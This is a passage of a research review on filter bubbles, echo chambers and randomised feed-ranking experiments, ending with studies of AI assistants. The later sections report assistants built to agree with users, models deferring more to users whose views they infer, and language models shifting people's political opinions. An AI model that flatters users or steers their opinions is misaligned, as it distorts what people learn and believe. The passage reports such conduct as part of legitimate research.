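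*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a wider range of research and concludes that LLMs reinforce dominant styles of writing and reasoning while marginalising others. The evidence is stronger for writing than for thought. Someone can accept a neutral paragraph from an LLM to finish an essay and still hold a firm opinion, although readers will see only the paragraph.

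### More alike and more confined

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) point out in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* that variety between people and variety within one person's choices can change independently. Personalisation that reduces homogenisation may therefore still narrow what each person reads. If the courier reads only about vans and the teacher only about health, their reading differs, but each is confined to one subject. Everyone in the city could instead read the same wide range of articles, which would make them alike without confining anyone. A filter can also reduce both kinds of variety at once.

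In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a GPT model to choose between two pages that a Facebook user really followed, using data from 1,000 users. One version had no information about the user. The other had the user's age, gender, some of their other favourite pages and a summary of their posts. Both versions favoured popular pages, which made users' choices more alike. The effect was more than two and a half times as large without personalisation (d = 0.21 against 0.08). But the personalised version narrowed each user's range of topics more (d = 0.31 against 0.21). All these effects were small.

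In a second study, the GPT model chose films, books and podcasts for 348 people, who also chose for themselves. Without personalisation, its choices were again much less distinctive than people's own, but with personalisation they were more distinctive, so personalised agents do not always make people more alike. The personalised choices still covered a narrower range than the unpersonalised ones. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) also found a benefit: personalisation was associated with greater creativity among the best campaigns that people produced with AI.

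Opinions could follow the same pattern. The courier's assistant might discuss the road charge only in terms of costs, and the teacher's only in terms of health, while both repeat the same mistaken forecast of how much traffic will fall. The courier and the teacher would have less to talk about, but they would share an error that neither could correct for the other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore treat the narrowing of public debate and the hardening of individual beliefs as separate risks that can occur together.

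Much may depend on whether people let AI choose for them or only sort their options. Matz and colleagues also gave people 150 items to choose from, either in random order or sorted by a general or personalised AI recommendation. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were. But everyone could browse all 150 items, whereas social media users typically see only part of their feed.

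## Do personal filters shut people into filter bubbles and echo chambers?

If a post in favour of the road charge sits too far down the courier's feed, the courier may never see its argument. Researchers have studied how often filters hide opposing views this way for more than ten years. Most of the evidence suggests that people's own choices narrow what they see more than filters do, and that only a minority of people see mostly one side. But nearly all of this evidence comes from feeds and lists of links, not from assistants that write an answer.

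### Four ways to measure exposure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the courier hears only one side of the debate about the charge.

| Method | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing records | Asks the courier to install software that logs the pages they visit | A log of visits leaves out what the courier saw and skipped. It usually leaves out phone apps too, and people who agree to install such software may be unusual. |
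| Platform data | Collects posts, shares and follows, or gets the company's records of what appeared in the feed | The data usually cover one platform, and very active users dominate public posts. |
| Automated test accounts | Sets up an account that behaves like the courier and records what the platform recommends | The account follows a fixed rule, while real people pick and choose. |
| Surveys | Asks the courier where they get news and how often they meet opposing views | People forget what they saw and may exaggerate how varied it was. |

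Platform data can also lead to circular reasoning, as Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. A researcher may guess people's politics from whom they follow, then find that people follow others with the same politics.

Studies of search and video often give every article from a website, or every video from a channel, the same political score. If the local paper ran one article for the charge and one against it, both would get the same score, which would not show that the courier saw only the article against it.

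### Facebook: like-minded friends, little politics

In 2015 Bakshy and colleagues at Facebook published a study using data that outsiders lacked on which links had appeared on people's screens. They found that individual choice mattered more than the ranking algorithm in determining whether people saw political views they disagreed with. Quartz mentions their employer as a reason for caution.

Ranking may still have an effect even if choice matters more. Some apparent choices on a social network also start with a suggestion from the platform. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Wolfowicz and colleagues, who found that Twitter often recommended accounts that matched a user's politics.

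A team of academics and Meta employees later examined 2020 data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report that most of what people saw came from like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups whose predicted politics resembled their own. For the median user the share was just over half, and political news and information made up less than 7% of content, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Out of 300 posts, a typical user might see a little over 150 from like-minded sources, but only about 20 about politics. The posts from like-minded sources include non-political ones, such as a birthday photo from a cousin with similar politics.

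Almost half of the feed came from other sources, so it was far from a sealed bubble. The 7% may be too low, though, because a neighbour's complaint about parking can express an opinion on the road charge without counting as political news. The figures also can't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from that of people's choice of friends, because both shaped the feed.

### Google: what people saw and what they clicked

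Search makes it easier to separate what people are shown from what they choose, because researchers can save a page of results and see which link the person clicks. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) did this in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Volunteers let a browser extension save their Google results during the American elections, 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

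| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years, the gap in the sites people visited was more than three times the gap in the results Google showed them. The words people typed and personal characteristics such as age largely explained the small differences in results. If the courier searches for "driving charge rip-off" and the teacher for "traffic fumes school", they will get different results even if the search engine has no data about either of them.

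This is good evidence that Google's results did not create political filter bubbles at the time, although it comes from a fairly small number of volunteers. It is weaker evidence about Google today, because Google's tailored AI summaries did not exist in 2020.

### YouTube: is there a rabbit hole?

Critics have more specifically accused YouTube's recommendations of leading people step by step towards extreme videos, down a so-called rabbit hole. Early research seemed to support them. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommender system. In one of the seven, Schmitt and colleagues found that extremist videos could be as few as two clicks away from videos made to counter extremism.

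But even where recommendations lead to more slanted videos, few people may follow them, and the slant may increase only slightly. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* describes automated accounts that followed chains of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing. However, these accounts started near the ends of the scale, so they had little room to move.

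Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, along with the recommendations YouTube showed them. Their paper, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, distinguishes "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalised, from "extremist" channels, which include those of white supremacists. Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel. The researchers defined a rabbit hole by adding one condition at a time.

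| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video... | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| with no further condition | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| and the new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| and the person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| or to any other channel of the same type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

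YouTube's recommendations rarely led people to alternative channels for the first time, but they kept offering more alternative videos to those who already watched them. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of all views of alternative videos. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came directly from pages outside YouTube, such as other social networks. When someone was watching an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to another one.

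Chen and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. YouTube had also changed its system in 2019 to recommend fewer borderline videos, so some people who were subscribed to these channels in 2020 may have discovered them through the old recommendations. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that records like these cannot rule out that an algorithm helped introduce viewers to such videos.

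Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the algorithm from the viewer in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Their experiment worked like this:

1. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right videos.
2. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
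3. One account went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
4. The other three followed recommendations instead. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and larger for far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so 20 more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06. That is noticeable on a scale where the typical spread between videos is 0.08.

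In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to videos a centrist had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. So a viewer who started choosing different videos would leave a YouTube filter bubble fairly quickly.

The experiment shows that YouTube's suggestions were milder than what its far-right viewers chose to watch. But these viewers had been getting recommendations too, and may have picked out the more partisan ones, so the experiment does not show that they would have found the same videos without YouTube's suggestions. It also covers only desktop viewing after the changes of 2019.

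### Why the reviews disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies from before the end of 2023. They counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. Yet they report that an earlier review by Arguedas and colleagues for the Reuters Institute found no evidence for the echo chamber hypothesis. Another review, by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, covered nearly 500 articles and found that social media made people's news more varied and also helped like-minded groups to form.

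Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Of the 129 studies, 85 analysed digital traces, usually by mapping who interacts with whom, and these tended to find echo chambers. The surveys mostly asked about everything people read and watched, including newspapers and television, and tended not to find them. Suppose the courier reposts only complaints by other drivers, but also reads the local paper and argues about the charge with the teacher. A map of reposts would put the courier in an echo chamber and a survey would not, though both would describe the courier's behaviour correctly.

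The same difference may explain a contradiction about politically active people. Surveys find that they are less likely to be in echo chambers, but studies of platform data find that the most active users are more likely to be in them. Someone who cares about politics may read widely but post only in support of one side.

Findings also vary by platform and country. Facebook users see more partisan news than users of Reddit, which gives people more control over what it recommends. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, Wang and colleagues found that reposting promoted polarisation while commenting encouraged consensus. Fifty-four of the studies covered the United States. Studies of the US and Britain supported the existence of echo chambers more often than studies of Germany, France and the Netherlands did. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that divided countries may produce divided networks, rather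 than the reverse.

The count of 76 to 26 is therefore a poor guide to how common echo chambers are. It partly reflects which data researchers could get, mostly from Twitter and Facebook, and journals may prefer positive results. Few of the studies looked at TikTok or WhatsApp. Hardly any measured echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, by testing whether members had learned to distrust outsiders. Most of this research covers whom people hear or interact with, and offers little evidence about whom they would believe.

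### How many people, and who?

About a fifth of American Facebook users got a large share of their feed from like-minded sources in 2020, according to the Niskanen Center discussion. But that figure covers only Facebook. In Hartmann and colleagues' review, several studies of people's whole range of media found only minimal signs of echo chambers.

Extreme material has a much smaller regular audience. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 15% of people watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. About seven people, 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. The exact figure is uncertain because the group is so small, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found a small group in a much larger sample. About 1% of the viewing histories in that sample showed a strongly far-right news diet, while 66% were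 centrist.

Chen and colleagues had 2018 survey answers for most of their participants, so they could compare people's earlier attitudes with what they watched in 2020. Hostile sexism was the best predictor of how much time people spent on alternative videos. The survey measured it with statements such as the claim that women complain of discrimination after losing fairly to men. The model predicts 0.4 minutes a week of alternative videos for people with the lowest score and 383 minutes for people with the highest. The attitudes came before this viewing, although earlier videos could have contributed to them.

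Visits to unreliable news sites were similarly concentrated. In Robertson and colleagues' study, about 12% of participants made 90% of these visits, and the heaviest users tended to be older and strongly Republican.

Small percentages can still mean many people. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States. If 3% of them met all of Chen and colleagues' conditions, as in the study, that would be about 7.5 million people. But that figure includes anyone who followed such a recommendation even once. Anyone trying to steer most of the population would have to use feeds that also carry opposing views.

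### When the filter writes the answer

An AI assistant can change what people ask as well as what they find. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* by asking 115 Americans to research a disputed topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Participants used an ordinary search box, a GPT-4 assistant that linked to its sources, or a GPT-4 assistant that did not. All three drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. In a second experiment, the researchers added assistants biased towards or against the user's existing view.

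The one-sidedness score was the percentage of a person's questions that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. Three questions in favour and two against would score 20 (60% minus 40%).

| Tool | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.5 |
| Neutral assistant | 15.0 |
| Neutral assistant with links | 16.2 |
| Assistant that agreed with the user | 42.9 |
| Assistant that disagreed with the user | 12.3 |

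People asked only three or four questions each, so a score of 15 means about half a question more in favour than against. With the agreeable assistant, the difference was about one and a half questions. People were chattier and more opinionated with the assistants than in the search box. An agreeable answer may also have encouraged more one-sided questions, as when one participant replied, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. People's questions were hardly more balanced with the disagreeable assistant than with the neutral one.

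One-sided questions did not necessarily produce one-sided information. People who used the neutral assistants wrote essays that favoured their own side no more than the essays of people who used ordinary search. The assistants blended several documents into each answer, whereas search users could skip articles they disliked, and clicked on 4.5 agreeing articles for every 3.3 opposing ones. Still, assistant users spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on those that didn't. They also had trouble noticing bias in their own favour. People with the agreeable assistant rated it only slightly more biased towards their side than people with the neutral assistant rated theirs, and chance could explain the difference.

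The experiment was short, required at least three questions and used a model from 2023. Its search box was also much cruder than Google, which may have encouraged bland keywords. Still, the experiment shows that an algorithm's influence is harder to separate from a user's choice when the two interact through conversation. Robertson and colleagues' study treated the words people typed as their own choice, but in this experiment people's choice of words depended partly on the tool.

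Sharma and colleagues built the agreeable assistants on purpose, but a commercial assistant would have to work out its user's views from what the user says or from stored memory. In the test of nine leading models, such clues made the models defer more to users in debates. However, an assistant that defers to someone in a debate can still give them all the relevant facts, and a filter bubble forms only if it leaves some out or buries them.

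Personalisation can also change how certain a fact sounds. Gârbacea observes that some people want answers that acknowledge uncertainty while others want confident ones, and treats both preferences as legitimate. But satisfying both could give people different impressions of the same policy. Suppose the council forecasts that the charge will cut traffic by between 2% and 20%. An assistant could tell the teacher, who likes confident answers, that the charge will cut traffic, and tell the courier, who likes cautious ones, that nobody knows by how much.

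The findings about users probably apply to assistants as well as feeds. People who look for agreement in search results are likely to look for it in a chat, and a small minority will probably do so far more than everyone else. The reassuring findings about algorithms apply less well to assistants. YouTube could recommend only existing videos, and Google gave people several links to choose from, but an assistant gives one answer and can write a new one for each person. For now, people's varied other sources limit the effect, since hardly anyone relies mainly on a chatbot for news.

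The methods need to change too. Suppose ten facts about the road charge matter, five in favour and five against. The courier's assistant mentions four of the facts against the charge and one in favour, while the teacher's mentions four in favour and one against. If both assistants cite the same council document and newspaper article, a study that scores sources will find no difference between them.

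## Does changing a feed change what people believe?

A feed can bury every argument for the road charge without changing the courier's mind. Comparing people who have different feeds can't show whether feeds change opinions, because a person's feed partly reflects what they already thought. Researchers therefore assign feeds at random. Since 2020, several teams have done this with thousands of real users, for between one week and six months. Each time, the new ranking changed what people saw. It usually changed their opinions very little, but an experiment on X moved some political opinions by about five percentage points.

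### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta employees jointly ran a set of experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Their turnout and knowledge of the news did not differ significantly either, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

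Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble idea more directly. For three months, they ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded posts fell to 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% for the other users, or about 92 posts a day instead of 143. Posts from sources with opposing politics made up less than half of the difference, and posts from politically neutral sources made up the rest. The users whose feeds were changed also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

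Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including belief in false claims and affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing political side). None measurably changed. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical spread between people. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03.

Effects that small could still affect a vote. Suppose opinion on the road charge follows a bell curve centred on indifference. If everyone's opinion shifted 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, nearly 5% of residents would change sides. With a shift of 0.03, about 1% would.

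The experiment was also better suited to finding polarisation than a shift by everyone in the same direction. Most of its measures recorded how closely people's views matched those of their own side. If every participant had moved slightly to the right, Republicans would have scored higher and Democrats lower, and the average might have stayed the same.

Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project's academic team, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had not changed. Perhaps three months was too short, the platforms had already existed for too long, or people had too many other sources of information. Neil Malhotra, who worked on both experiments, suggests in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that people with a duller feed may watch cable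 television instead.

### Did Meta change the feed during the study?

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit claims of voter fraud and other inflammatory material. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the feed used for comparison.

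Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's own feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in the period after the election, roughly the second half of the experiment. Even if the emergency changes caused that whole drop and had been in force from the start, Facebook's ordinary feed would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This is only a rough estimate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

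Facebook also changed the feed more than once while the experiment was running. It stopped demoting posts with keywords linked to voter fraud on 30 November and relaxed its demotion of probable hate speech in early December, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). Jackson's source is a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote, which describes 12 of the 63 measures.

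The original authors stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and had warned readers that another algorithm might give other results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures, while the project's independent observer recalled little discussion of them among the researchers. The argument has continued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, reject a related charge that Meta controlled how the researchers coded their variables.

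Most of this dispute concerns what people saw, but it also matters for attitudes, because Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. A less cautious one might have had more effect on attitudes. In the like-minded experiment, the emergency measures presumably reached both groups, so they probably did not bias the comparison, though they may have made like-minded posts milder than usual.

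### X in 2023: switching the algorithm on

The Meta researchers took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave it to people who had been doing without it. In 2023 X let its users choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that includes posts by strangers, and "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. This allowed the researchers to work without X's cooperation:

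1. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. About three-quarters used the algorithmic one, which was the default.
2. They assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer.
3. They surveyed people's political views at the end, and 4,965 people answered.
4. They compared people who had switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

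| Outcome | Algorithm switched on, in percentage points (95% interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
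| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the last column. Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. So a person could remain an independent, feel no colder towards Democrats, and still come to think worse of Zelensky. The shift in views seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

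The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed (27%, against 21%), as was the share of conservative posts (17%, against 15%). The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the political effect may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. He adds that the same ranking could favour other politics elsewhere. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a deliberate political preference by the platform's owner.

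Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the important comparison is between two groups of about 600. By the rule from Kohavi and colleagues, groups of that size can reliably detect a change of about 7 points on the Trump question, but the estimated change was only 5.5. Statistically significant results from studies that are too small tend to be overestimates, and the true effect could be under 1 point or over 10. The evidence that some shift occurred is stronger. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21), and a change that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand.

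### Why did switching it off do nothing?

Two effects can be the same size even if only one is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance would produce this much asymmetry on the Trump question about one time in ten, even if the two switches had equal and opposite effects. The asymmetry is much clearer for the combined index, which barely moved when people gave up the algorithm and, if anything, moved slightly further in the conservative direction.

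Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is which accounts people follow. Suppose the courier tries the algorithmic feed, likes a post by a conservative activist and follows the account. If the courier goes back to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will be there too. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

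If this explanation is right, the X and Meta results are compatible. Meta's users had lived with ranked feeds for years before the researchers changed anything, and they kept their friends, pages and groups. Solomon Messing of New York University made a similar argument in a letter to *Science*, suggesting that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise the networks people form. People who leave a platform, by contrast, lose the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, and one from 2020 in which it reduced net votes for Trump, although the second result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

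There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average, and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a strong wish to control one's own feed. Second, if years of exposure had fixed the views of Facebook's users, newer users should have responded more to a change. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This evidence is only indirect, because their experiment demoted like-minded sources and left the rest of the algorithm running.

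### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two feeds changes hundreds of posts at once, including non-political ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. They built a browser extension that passed each post in a participant's X feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four. In the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

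After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and 0.17 to 4.79), partly because only 1,256 people completed the study. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Roughly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in how much people used it. Someone who showed people more of these posts to provoke hostility might therefore get few complaints and lose little business.

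*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer test, found a similar effect. From September 2024 to February 2025, it tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. One ranking promoted reasoned or compassionate posts, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones a language model predicted would interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth favoured posts that defied party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

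Across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' main index of affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Only the ranking that also demoted insults and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

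The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also reach phones and give people a reason to write their posts differently. The sample leaned Democratic. Fewer than half of the participants can have completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts distorted the results.

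### Recommended videos and search results

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. They varied whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted, and tried to imitate both filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the changes had little effect on opinions about policy. Participants interacted with the site about 31,000 times, or three or four times each on average. The experiments are therefore a fair test of an evening's viewing, but they provide little evidence about the effects of watching for a year.

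Search rankings have produced far larger effects. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. In most of them, Americans used a mock search engine to read about the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same pages, but the order favoured one candidate, favoured the other or was mixed. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,100 people, the number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37%, so for every 100 supporters before the search there were about 137 after it. Few participants noticed the bias, and even fewer did when the researchers placed one result favouring the other candidate near the top.

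However, most of these people knew nothing about the candidates beforehand and had no reason to care who won. Almost everything they learned came from the search engine, and they answered immediately after using it. A resident who has argued about the road charge for months would be much harder to persuade. Epstein and Robertson partly addressed this objection in their last experiment by recruiting 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election. These voters knew the candidates and could vote for them, and the increase fell to about 11%.

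That is still a large effect, but undecided voters are only part of an electorate, and the researchers had again had them briefly use a deliberately one-sided search engine. Voters outside the experiment would also have heard from parties, relatives and television. The results probably apply best to questions on which people have no opinion yet and don't look for other information, such as an election for a minor local office or a new technical proposal. The road charge would have been such a question on the day the council announced it.

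### Small effects on millions of people

Two older Facebook experiments found effects too small to detect without a huge sample. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million American users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed, with photos of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. In a 2012 paper, Robert Bond and colleagues used public voting records to estimate that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, or around one for every 180 people who saw it. Most of the extra voters were influenced indirectly, through friends who had received the message. A version without the photos made no measurable difference.

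Adam Kramer and colleagues reported the second experiment in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts or some of the negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people, without asking for their specific consent. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Posts are an imperfect guide to how people feel, and some people may just have been matching their friends' tone.

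Both experiments show that a platform can deliberately produce a tiny, measurable effect, but neither shows a change in anyone's political beliefs. The first got people to vote without telling them whom to vote for, and the second changed the words people used.

### How large the effects are, and how long they last

The X experiment gives the largest estimate of how an ordinary, working feed changes political opinions. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults say they use X. If the algorithm moved all of them by 5 points on some question, national opinion would move by about 1 point (0.21 × 5). This figure probably overstates the effect the algorithm could still have, because the experiment covered only active users, and most people on X were already using the algorithm when the experiment began.

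Nobody yet knows whether such effects build up over time. The X results weakly suggest that they level off. After seven weeks with the algorithm, 40.9% of the newcomers had no positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of people who had used the algorithm all along. On the Trump question, the newcomers had slightly overtaken the long-term users, by 25.2% to 23.4%. If the two groups are comparable, most of the algorithm's effect appeared within weeks. But they differ in age, education and habits, so the match may be a coincidence. The experiments on hostile posts are also compatible with a plateau, since six months of Stray and colleagues' rankings did not produce a larger change than one week of Piccardi and colleagues' did, although the two experiments ranked posts differently.

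There is even less evidence about how quickly effects fade. The anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues measured within the feed had disappeared by the final survey. The views of people who switched off X's algorithm had not moved back after seven weeks, but this suggests a lasting effect only if the algorithm had shifted their views in the first place. None of these experiments included a follow-up a year later.

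The usual design may also hide some of the effect. Researchers compare people whose feeds they changed with people whose feeds they left alone, but the two groups live in the same society. If a new ranking turns the courier against the road charge and the courier then persuades a colleague in the control group, both have changed their minds and the experiment records no difference between them. The results for friends of friends in Bond and colleagues' study suggest that such spillovers can be larger than the direct effect. An experiment on a few thousand people also cannot show how politicians, newspapers and activists would behave if everybody's feed changed at once. Some might write whatever the new ranking rewards, while others might campaign against it.

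The effect of changing a feed also depends on when the change is made. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the switch to a chronological feed month by month, and finds that it would have raised engagement in about a third of the months. Effects on opinions could vary just as much, and the two best-known sets of experiments each cover one season on platforms that have changed since. Nearly all the participants were adults who had used social media for years. No experiment has randomly assigned feeds to teenagers who are opening their first account and have not yet decided whom to follow.

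## How far can a personal AI assistant move its user's opinions?

An assistant can argue with the courier directly and answer each objection, while a feed can only show the courier other people's posts. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI trying to persuade them often shifts people's agreement with a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift is gone within months, and giving the AI personal data about its user makes the shift only slightly larger. None of these experiments followed the political opinions of people who used a slanted assistant every day.

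### What one conversation does

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average and in which the model argued for one side. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side across the versions of the experiment, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points.

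A shift of 9 points measures how far opinions moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A courier who moves from 30 to 39 on the road charge still opposes it, while a neighbour who moves from 45 to 54 now supports it. These figures therefore can't be converted directly into referendum votes.

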